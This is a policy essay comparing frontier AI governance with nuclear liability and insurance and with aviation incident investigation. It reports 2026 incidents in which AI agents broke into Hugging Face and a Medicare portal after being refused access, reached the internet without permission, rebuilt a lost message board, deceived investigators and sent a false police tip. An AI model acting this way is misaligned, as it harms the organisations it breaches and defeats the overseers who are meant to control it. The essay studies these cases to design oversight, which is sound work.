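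In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the view that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and says that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. This is true of reactors, where better training and equipment have reduced the risk of accidents. The blogger thezvi replies that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can make the risks very small. Reactor owners can support such a claim with failure records and decades of operation, but AI developers have no comparable evidence for a model more capable than any before it.

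### Who chooses the limit?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI developers of borrowing the language of safety engineering while setting their own, weaker limits. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr held that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the size of a risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to accept. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks of daily life.

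On this view, the risk limit comes first, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by using a safety case to produce a target. Other developers promise that their models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what that means or how likely it is allowed to be. By contrast, equipment at the strictest level of a common engineering standard may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

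They are right that the companies choose the limits, and the European code and the American audit laws leave much of that choice to the companies. Their paper is less persuasive where it treats harm from a model's own autonomy as speculative. The paper appeared before OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. They also insist that engineers can assess safety only for a specific use, which would leave out the general abilities that make a stolen model dangerous in anyone's hands.

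A legislature setting a risk limit for AI could not simply copy the NRC's number. Suppose a large early release would eventually kill 10,000 people. At one in 100,000 a year, the average toll per reactor is 0.1 deaths a year. An AI catastrophe that killed a billion people would have an average toll of 10,000 deaths a year at the same frequency. Reducing that to 0.1 would require a probability of one in ten billion a year, which no test could confirm. The British duty leads to an equally extreme result. Halving a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a billion deaths would be worth about 10 billion pounds a year at 2 million pounds a life, so almost any precaution, including not training the model, would count as reasonably practicable.

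### The price of a licence

Many critics of nuclear regulation think it made a useful technology slow and expensive to build. NuScale, an American company, spent more than 500 million dollars preparing an application of about 12,000 pages for its small reactor design. It applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC's certification took effect in early 2023. Delay can also lead to deaths from air pollution, because the alternative to a reactor has often been a coal plant. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million such deaths.

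Safety rules explain only part of the cost of building reactors. In 2020, Eash-Gates and colleagues analysed five decades of American construction data and found that indirect expenses, such as supervising labour, caused more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. South Korea's construction costs fell over time, even though it also licenses its reactors. Governments can also speed up reviews. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

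Even 18 months would be far too long for AI. In September 2026 OpenAI was preparing to release a successor to GPT-6 Astra within weeks of the original, and cancelled it only because the new model had performed poorly in safety tests. Belfield expects a risk assessment to cost little compared with a frontier training run. That may be true, but the delay is a bigger problem than the money. A regulator that took a year to assess each model would hold up everything the model could be used for, including medical research, while one that took two weeks would have to rely largely on the developer's own tests.

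Slow licensing also affects AI differently from nuclear power, because AI models can cross borders. A company in Ohio can use a foreign model over the internet or download one and run it on its own computers, whereas a household there cannot buy its electricity from an unlicensed reactor in another country.

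## Liability and insurance for catastrophic accidents

Liability law works mostly after an accident, by making whoever caused the harm pay for it, whereas a regulator who licenses a model has to judge its safety before anyone uses it. A company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful, and it can choose its precautions without waiting for an official to approve them.

In most accident cases the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives two examples: rubble from a blasting site hits a passer-by, and a neighbour's pet tiger bites off someone's hand. Both victims can claim compensation even if the blaster and the tiger's owner took reasonable precautions.

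### Dynamite, tigers and dogs

The traditional liability rule for animals depends on the species. A tiger's owner is liable for its first bite, however strong the cage was, while a dog's owner is liable only if he was careless or already knew that this dog was dangerous. Many American states have since made the rule for dogs stricter.

For activities, American courts apply strict liability to those they consider "abnormally dangerous". Many courts weigh six factors from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law:

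- how likely the activity is to cause harm;
- how serious the harm would be;
- whether reasonable care would remove the risk;
- how common the activity is;
- whether the place is suitable for it;
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger.

The third factor often decides the case. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to hold a chemical company strictly liable for a toxic leak from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that careful handling could have prevented the leak, so the threat of a negligence claim was enough.

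When an activity remains dangerous even if done carefully, strict liability also affects whether a company does it at all. A court hearing a negligence claim examines how carefully a crew set its explosives, but seldom whether the company should have dug instead. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the damage, so it has to consider both. Strict liability can also be defended as fair, because a blaster endangers neighbours who pose no such danger to him, whereas drivers endanger one another about equally.

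Weil puts the development of frontier AI in the same category as blasting. The comparison is fairly good, because few companies train such models and nobody knows a standard of care that would make them safe. It is much weaker for the use of AI, which is now as ordinary as driving. The rule that owners are strictly liable for a dog they know to be dangerous could lead to a similar result. An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission in May 2026, so the company arguably knew about this behavior before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

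### When the harm exceeds the assets

Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win, but it does not give the defendant more money to pay them. Suppose a company has assets of $50 billion and its model has a 0.001 chance per year of causing $1 trillion in harm.

Expected harm: 0.001 × 1 trillion = 1 billion dollars a year

Expected liability: 0.001 × 50 billion = 50 million dollars a year

The company bears 5 per cent of the risk it creates. If a precaution that costs 100 million dollars a year would halve the chance of an accident, society would gain 500 million dollars a year, but the company would save only 25 million. It therefore has no financial reason to take the precaution. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a court's judgment cannot make it pay in full.

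*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines which AI companies would be judgment-proof, or unable to pay, if they owed 20 billion dollars, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Cristian Trout, who works for the AI insurer Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay, that smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise the money from investors. OpenAI's position has improved since then. It was worth 300 billion dollars in March 2025, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that it was seeking funds at a valuation of about 1.4 trillion.

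Trout concludes that a lack of assets is not the industry's main problem, but this depends on the size of the claim he chose. A claim for 1 trillion dollars would exceed the net assets of every company on his list. His argument that even a solvent company may take too little care is more persuasive. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep 20 billion dollars in cash for accidents. They are racing for a market that they expect to transform the world, and founders tend to be optimists. Safety research also benefits competitors who have not paid for it.

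### How the Price-Anderson Act works

The same problem held up nuclear power in the 1950s, when electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without insurance and no insurer would cover the worst accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that reactor owners must assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public. After a severe release of radioactive material, they must also give up most of their legal defences, which makes their liability close to strict. In return, the act caps what they owe.

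| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurers, funded by the owner's premiums | 500 million dollars per site |
| Retrospective premiums, due only after an accident | The owners of all 95 covered reactors | Up to about 158 million dollars per reactor, or 15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5 per cent more, which brings the total to about 16.3 billion dollars |
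| Anything further | Congress decides | No fixed amount or source |

The first layer of insurance is cheap, with an average premium of about 1.1 million dollars in 2025 for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Reactor owners pay nothing for the second layer until one of them has a large accident. Each owner would then pay at most 24.7 million dollars per reactor in any year, so the pool could take more than six years to pay in full.

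No accident has yet required money from the second layer. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, asked them to return what they did not spend, and got several thousand dollars back. The insurers eventually paid about 71 million dollars in claims and legal costs. Congress has extended the act several times, most recently to the end of 2065.

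European countries use similar layers with lower limits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, requires at least 700 million euros from private insurance, 500 million from the country concerned and 300 million from the member states together.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say that the cap subsidises nuclear power, because owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents and so need less insurance. Supporters reply that victims are guaranteed some money and probably get it faster than through ordinary lawsuits. Both claims can be true. Damage to the public from the Fukushima accident has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that owners would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident at three American reactors, and Congress would have to decide who paid the rest.

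The size of the subsidy depends on how often such accidents happen. Suppose one caused 200 billion dollars of damage, about 184 billion more than the cap. If large early releases occur once in 100,000 reactor-years, the NRC's benchmark, the expected uncovered damage is about 1.8 million dollars per reactor per year. If they are ten times as frequent, it is about 18 million. Economists' estimates of the subsidy have differed by a similar factor. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about 22 million dollars per reactor per year in 1990, and Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes recalculated it as 2.3 million in 1998.

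*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that the government has earned a modest net income from the system by charging fees for its promise to cover losses. This is weak evidence against a subsidy, because an insurer who charges far too little also makes money until the first large claim.

### Did insurers make reactors safer?

Insurance can make people less careful (moral hazard) unless the insurer monitors them. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the first layer of coverage, says in *Engineering for Safety* that its engineers inspect plants and recommend ways to reduce losses. It can also charge more for a plant that its engineers rate poorly. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the NRC's findings and with the industry's safety index.

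The correlation shows that the insurers can recognise a badly run plant, but not that they made plants safer, since the NRC was inspecting the same plants. The surcharges are probably too small to matter much. Doubling the average premium would cost a plant another 1.1 million dollars a year, compared with electricity sales of hundreds of millions.

The stronger evidence concerns the plant owners' own inspection institute. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the institute once got a company's chief executive removed by showing its ignored warnings to the company's board and the NRC. Owners must belong to the institute to get property insurance from the industry's mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The shared pool also gives each owner a financial interest in the safety of everyone else's reactors. But Congress created that pool in 1975, and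 the owners founded the institute only after the Three Mile Island accident. Fear of another accident and of the government's response may have mattered more than the shared costs.

Trout also argues that insurers estimated the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, while a government report had estimated one every 20,000. A 1992 study found the insurers' figure closer to the record. But over a longer period, there have been three core-damage accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one in roughly 6,700. That rate is closer to the government's estimate, although reactors may have become safer since 1981.

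### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophes that no court could compensate. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he faults current American law for requiring victims to prove negligence and for allowing punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, only in narrow circumstances. He would apply strict liability and use punitive damages to "pull forward" the cost of the catastrophe, as he puts it in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The developer would pay when a smaller accident showed that it had been running the larger risk.

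For example, suppose that a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing 10 trillion dollars of harm, an expected cost of 1 billion. It also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, with damage of 50 million dollars. If courts add punitive damages of 10 billion dollars to the compensation for the smaller accident, the developer faces an expected payment of

0.1 × 10 billion = 1 billion dollars

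The expected punitive damages then equal the expected cost of the catastrophe, so the developer has the right incentive to prevent it. The method fails if smaller accidents are rare. If the chance of one were 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages would have to be 1 trillion dollars, and the developer would again be unable to pay. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce smaller accidents as warnings.

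Trout raises further objections in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). The awards might be unconstitutional, because in the example they are 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be acceptable. Juries would also have to guess how closely a small accident is related to a catastrophe, and their guesses would vary widely. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, a jury would have to decide how much more likely a disaster is when hundreds of agents cooperate in an attack. Companies might respond by spending money on lawyers instead of safety.

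A company could also prevent only the small accidents, which would remove the warnings without reducing the large risk. Weil concedes this in a discussion of his proposal. He would set higher punitive damages for the kinds of accident whose prevention most reduces the large risk. This solution is logical, but the jury would have to estimate another quantity that nobody has measured.

### Compulsory insurance with the state behind it

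Trout's own proposals follow the nuclear model more closely. He would make developers strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Victims could claim only from the developer, not from its suppliers or customers. The law would cap this liability and require insurance for it.

In his 2025 article, Trout warns against a broad insurance requirement with low limits, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries. He wants a few frontier developers each to carry at least 2 billion dollars of cover for named catastrophes, from an insurer they do not individually own. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6 to 10 per cent of the limit per year, compared with about 0.2 per cent for a nuclear site. He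 expects the market to fail above 500 million dollars, so the developers would have to found a mutual, or the government would force insurers to form a pool.

A two-billion-dollar policy would cover only 0.2 per cent of a trillion-dollar loss, so it would do little for the victims of a catastrophe. Its main value would be to create an insurer with money at stake and a right to inspect developers. A mutual insurer would have the necessary expertise, since developers could lend it their engineers, but its owners would be the companies it was supposed to restrain.

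For losses that no insurer can cover, Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee before each large training run. In the earlier example, the fee would be 1 billion dollars, the full expected cost of the catastrophe. Because developers pay in advance, the fee doesn't depend on a smaller accident happening first or on the developer being solvent after a catastrophe. To set the fee, the government would survey experts and reward answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. In theory, this makes honesty each expert's best strategy if most of the others are honest. The fees would help fund safety research.

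The survey can at best show what experts believe, and they may all be wrong. If their estimates of the probability of the $10 trillion catastrophe ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred, the corresponding fees would range from $10 million to $100 billion.

Weil's and Trout's views have moved closer together. By February 2026, Harvard College (2026) had announced a talk in which Weil would combine strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view that liability should merely fill gaps until regulation arrives, while Trout presents liability and insurance as a complement to regulation.

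### Safe harbours

Other proposals would limit the liability of developers who meet certain standards. In 2025 Dean Ball proposed that government-approved private bodies certify developers, who would then be safe from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish specified information about the models.

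A safe harbour gives developers a reason to meet the standard but much less reason to exceed it, even if they know of a danger it overlooks. It also differs from the Price-Anderson bargain, in which reactor owners got a cap in exchange for near-strict liability and guaranteed payment. Someone harmed through a certified developer's model might have nobody to claim from except the person who misused it.

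### What insurers and legislators have done

Ordinary business policies probably cover most small AI losses, such as a chatbot's false statement to a customer, because they do not mention AI. But Trout reports that insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026. Specialist cover has also appeared. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London backed a policy from Armilla, a start-up, for losses caused by malfunctioning AI tools.

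Existing insurance policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks.

Legislators have not adopted anything like Price-Anderson for AI. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove what caused their harm. A separate EU directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes producers liable without proof of carelessness when a defect injures someone. In California, a law in force since January 2026 stops defendants from arguing that they are not liable because an AI system acted autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, would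 let people sue AI developers under product liability law.

### Proving what caused the harm

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI, but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. After a reactor accident, investigators can measure the radiation and trace it to one plant. Even so, a court dismissed about 2,000 health claims from Three Mile Island because the residents could not show that they had received enough radiation to make them ill.

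Causation will often be harder to prove for AI. A terrorist who consulted a chatbot may also have used textbooks and another company's model, and a court would have to decide how much difference each one made. Trout thinks current law would probably hold none of the developers liable when agents from several companies cause harm by interacting. Insurers would also need to define what they cover, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

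Exclusive liability would simplify some of these cases. In 2026, several developers' models broke into real companies because of one contractor's flawed test. Under Trout's rule, the victims would know to claim from the developer, but the contractor would have less reason to be careful unless its customers could make it pay them back.

### Pricing without a record of losses

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that insurers normally want losses to be random, measurable and limited in size. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers can manage without much data if they know what to look for. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but insurers of business interruption had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Insurers did not charge for terrorism risk before September 2001. The worst accidents with general-purpose AI may well be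 unforeseen too, and insurers have handled unforeseen losses badly.

Accidents are also harder to insure when many customers use copies of the same model, because one flaw can cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of 10 million dollars each, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a full claim per year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and should budget 100 million dollars for them. If all the customers use a model with the same hidden flaw, the average is unchanged, but the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe 10 billion dollars at once.

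Trout replies that an insurer can still use crude measures, such as how widely a company deploys its models, and can refuse cover to customers who lack basic protections. This might slow reckless deployment, but it would not reward a developer for making a model safer in ways the insurer could not measure.

### Nobody left to pay

The nuclear pool works because the owners of 95 reactors split the cost and each needs a licence to operate. If five frontier developers split a $15 billion pool equally, each would owe $3 billion. For a $1 trillion loss, each would owe $200 billion, and the accident might already have bankrupted one of them.

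Published weights are harder still to insure. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without a licence, insurance or enough assets to pay damages. A government could require the developer to buy insurance before publishing, but copies would remain in use after the policy expired or the developer went bankrupt. A foreign developer might never have bought insurance.

The most extreme disasters would kill so many people that no court would remain to award damages and no victim would survive to claim them. Trout points out that governments are also judgment-proof against such a disaster, so a promise of state compensation would be worthless. His fee could still influence developers because they would pay it beforehand, but it would amount to a tax on an estimated risk, and the government would have no past disasters to correct the estimate with.

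## Aviation: incident reporting and accident investigation

Aviation investigators study accidents to prevent future ones. Under international standards, they should leave blame and liability to others, such as the courts and insurers that study the same accidents to decide who should pay.

### What investigators can demand

In the United States, an airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident immediately. It must also report certain dangerous malfunctions, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. The NTSB has been fully independent since 1975, when Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation. The department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the safety rules, and the board often has to point out the FAA's mistakes.

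The board's investigators can enter premises, take wreckage, copy records and compel testimony. They also need the industry's help, so the airline, the manufacturer and the unions may join an investigation as "parties" and lend their engineers. The parties help gather facts, but they may not send lawyers or insurers, and the board writes the analysis alone.

The board then publishes the probable cause and its recommendations. It can't order anyone to follow them, but the FAA must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal. In a lawsuit for damages, neither side may use the board's conclusions as evidence, though they may use many of the facts it gathered.

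### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided as the airliner was about to land on a runway at Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. Divers recovered the flight recorders from the Potomac River, and within six weeks the NTSB had published its first findings. The helicopter had been flying above the 200-foot limit for its route. The route was also unsafe, because even a helicopter at 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below an airliner approaching that runway.

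The board recommended closing that stretch of the route whenever the runway was in use, and the FAA did so within days. UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026) reports that the FAA later cut the airport's limit on arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, then raised it to 30 after a safety assessment. The article also reports that by May 2026 the FAA had stopped letting pilots near congested airports rely on sight to keep helicopters and airliners apart, and that controllers now have to separate them by radar.

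Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. These encounters were on record, but nobody had acted on the pattern. In November 2026 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that some of the weaknesses remained and made 25 recommendations of their own.

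### Pilots who report themselves

Flight recorders and radar don't show why a pilot misunderstood an instruction, and a pilot who fears punishment may not volunteer the reason. In December 1974, a TWA airliner heading to Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had almost hit the same mountain six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

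The FAA responded by paying for a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, removes identifying details from each report and sends out warnings about the hazards. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if it was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Because they are voluntary, they can reveal a hazard but not how common it is.

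The long-run airline safety record is excellent. MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that worldwide, one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a 39-fold improvement. Daleo's *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* gives US figures for all civil flying, including the small private aircraft that have most of the accidents. These show a slower decline, from about 6.6 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2010 to 4.5 in 2024.

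Some safety improvements came directly from accident investigations. After several crashes like TWA's, for instance, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when the plane is too close to the ground. Better engines, radar and flight simulators also made flying safer.

### A national security incident regime

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) combines aviation's rules with those for nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a safety case limited to threats such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document. For example, if the developer had claimed that its model could not help a novice attack the electricity grid and then found someone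 getting such help, it would have to report the incident.

Under Ortega's proposal, the developer would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency would coordinate any emergency response. Afterwards the agency could examine the model and the developer's records, find the cause, and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega bases the 24-hour deadline on existing practice. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours when a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, and nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity.

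The definition is clever because developers would decide in advance what counts as a failure, so staff would not have to judge during an emergency whether an event could plausibly lead to disaster. But it also gives developers a reason to make few or vague claims, because they would then have fewer failures to report. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency check that each case includes broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

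Two features of the proposal fit the events of 2026 less well. It covers only models that the public can use, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing. It also lets one agency both investigate failures and order the remedies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. If that agency had approved the safeguards that failed, it would be investigating its own decision. Congress made the NTSB independent to avoid this conflict.

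### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union all require frontier developers to report some incidents.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How soon | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Theft of weights or loss of control that injures or kills someone; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 million dollars per violation |
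| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Since amendments in 2026, much the same as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations |
| The EU's AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

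Unlike the European fine, the American ones are trivial for a frontier developer. All three laws also mostly require reports only after serious harm, whereas an airline has to report an engine that throws out debris even if the aircraft lands safely. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends requiring both, and extending the reporting duty to near misses and to models in training or internal use.

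The US government has asked for more than the states have. In October 2026, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and began designing a process for this. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the voluntary federal practices of the same month define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Attacks in which an outsider manipulates the agent fall under ordinary cybersecurity.

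### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an agent in internal training a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. In the early hours of 19 June in Australia, still 18 June in the United States, it broke into the portal and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

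- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach during a review of past agent activity.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a government mailbox that receives security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, staff found the email during a daily check.
- On 15 September, they confirmed the vulnerability.
- About four days later, the prime minister's office heard of it.

The government called the damage relatively minor, because the portal was an old system that held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was more troubled that the agent had kept going after the system refused it access, and that OpenAI had taken so long to tell his government. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that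 it should have responded better.

Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, 54 passed before OpenAI noticed. A 24-hour reporting rule that covered internal models would have removed nearly all of the remaining 29 days but none of the 54. Aviation law can concentrate on prompt notice because a crashed airliner is hard to overlook, but an AI developer may not know that anything has happened. Hoefer describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October, so most of that delay also came before discovery. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor agents and keep reliable logs.

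None of the three laws would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, which injured nobody. They also do not require a developer to tell an organisation that the developer's model has entered its systems.

OpenAI now promises to alert affected organisations as soon as it is confident that an incident has occurred, but has not committed to a deadline. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, who supports setting the rules by law, says that some governments want to know at once, while others prefer to wait for a deep analysis. Aviation resolves this conflict by asking for very little at first. An airline's initial notice gives the aircraft's position, what happened and the damage "so far as is known", and the analysis comes later.

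First accounts of incidents often need correcting, as OpenAI's account of the Medicare incident did. OpenAI wrote in an email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, in a statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). An outsider can catch such errors only with access to the underlying records.

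### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine what its agents had done. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their review to the events of 7 to 13 July. The terms of the review differed from those of an aviation investigation in almost every respect.

| | METR and Redwood Research | The NTSB after an airline crash |
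|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry | The company | The board, as the law requires |
| Scope | Agreed with the company | The board decides |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, and conversations with staff | Wreckage, records and testimony, by subpoena if necessary |
| Time | Three people, six days on site | Usually one to two years |
| Publication | The company could redact | The board publishes, with a few legal exceptions |

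In a post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, lists what the agreement left out: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, and whether its own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The NTSB would treat these questions as central. It could also have started with the warning signs in May and taken sworn testimony from the people who restarted the tests in July.

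The outside researchers could not run the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it and said that its own researchers had no access either. Crash investigators would face a similar problem if a failed engine were preserved but nobody could test it to find out why it failed. The researchers also had so little time that they relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which was another of the models in the attack. Commenters on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* say the full report describes one analysis that understated how deceptive an agent had been.

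In OpenAI's favour, it let the researchers in although no law required it to. It planned a two-day visit and invited them back twice when they needed more data. METR took no payment, although one commenter notes that OpenAI covered about $400,000 worth of model use. Redwood Research (2026) says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The findings are probably sound within their scope, but OpenAI set that scope while it was the company under investigation, and it can choose other investigators next time.

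### Proposals for a permanent board

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in the summer METR called for a more regular process, asking developers to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers.

In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell released a framework that would make developers report losses of control and give qualified auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Later that month, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a body that would set industry-wide containment standards and register and publish serious incidents. The Hungarian news site Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports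 that Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering mistakes and doesn't see them as signs of an existential risk. The aviation analogy would still apply if he is right, because the NTSB spends much of its time investigating engineering mistakes.

The closest copy of the NTSB would be the National Cyber and AI Investigations Board proposed in the ROOT CAUSE Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 18 November. The board would find the causes of major incidents and recommend remedies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, it could not regulate companies or assign liability, and it would need a majority vote to open an investigation.

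The bill would place the board inside the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency. This is a poor place for a body that may have to criticise the government. An earlier Cyber Safety Review Board sat in the same department and could not compel anyone to give evidence. In January 2025 the department dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

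A board would also need companies to be candid. Hoefer points out that an honest account of what failed, and when engineers knew, would help a plaintiff as much as a safety researcher. GovAI suggests piloting a safe harbour for companies that report early. NASA's system is only a partial precedent, because it protects individual pilots from the FAA but not airlines from victims' claims. NASA can also keep pilots anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company a report described.

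### Can AI afford to learn from accidents?

Boeing and Airbus make most large airliners, so a fault that investigators find in one aircraft may lead to repairs on thousands. Frontier AI also has few developers, and copies of one model are even more alike than aircraft of one type. But the full investigation of the Washington collision took about a year, and developers often replace their models sooner than that, so investigators would probably learn more of lasting value from test environments, logs and staff decisions than from the model.

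Aircraft also don't react to repairs, but AI agents can. OpenAI's agents, for example, built a second message board after losing the first. Even in aviation, deliberate acts are harder to prevent than faults, as the regulator's changes of mind after the Germanwings crash show.

The greatest difference is that aviation could survive its accidents. Hundreds of crashes taught it how to fly safely, and none of them threatened society as a whole. Suppose that an industry must go through n serious accidents to become safe, and that each has a probability q of being one from which society cannot recover. The chance of completing the lessons is

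(1 − q)^n

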